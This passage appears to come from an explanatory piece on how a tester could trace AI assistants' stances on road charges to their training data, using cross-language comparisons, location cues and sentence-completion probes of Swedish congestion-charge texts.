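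Model 2 supports road charges whoever asks, in either language. Unless the company adds hidden instructions to API requests, this default stance must come from the model's weights. The tester can then conclude that the model learned the stance in training, but not at which stage. If 60% of assistants pretrained on mostly supportive text behaved like this, and 40% of those pretrained on mostly opposing text did, the result would raise the chance that Model 2's pretraining text was mostly supportive only from 50% to 60%. A consistent stance across languages might even point to post-training, since a company that wants uniform behaviour would train for it.

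Model 3's answers are close to evenly split in English and strongly supportive in Swedish. Neither the user's view nor the choice of wording explains the 29-point difference. The model may have learned from different text in the two languages, or it may respond to Swedish questions as it would to a user who lives in Sweden and approves of the charge there. The tester can separate these explanations by adding "I live in Stockholm" to the English questions and "I live in Chicago" to the Swedish ones.

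If the answers still follow the language, text in Swedish is the more likely cause, although it could have entered in pretraining or post-training. The tester could then check whether the model can finish distinctive sentences from Swedish articles and official leaflets about the congestion charge. If it can, it probably trained on those documents or on copies of them. The tester could then conclude, at most, that Swedish training text probably made the model more supportive in Swedish. Most of the Swedish text about road charges could still be against them.
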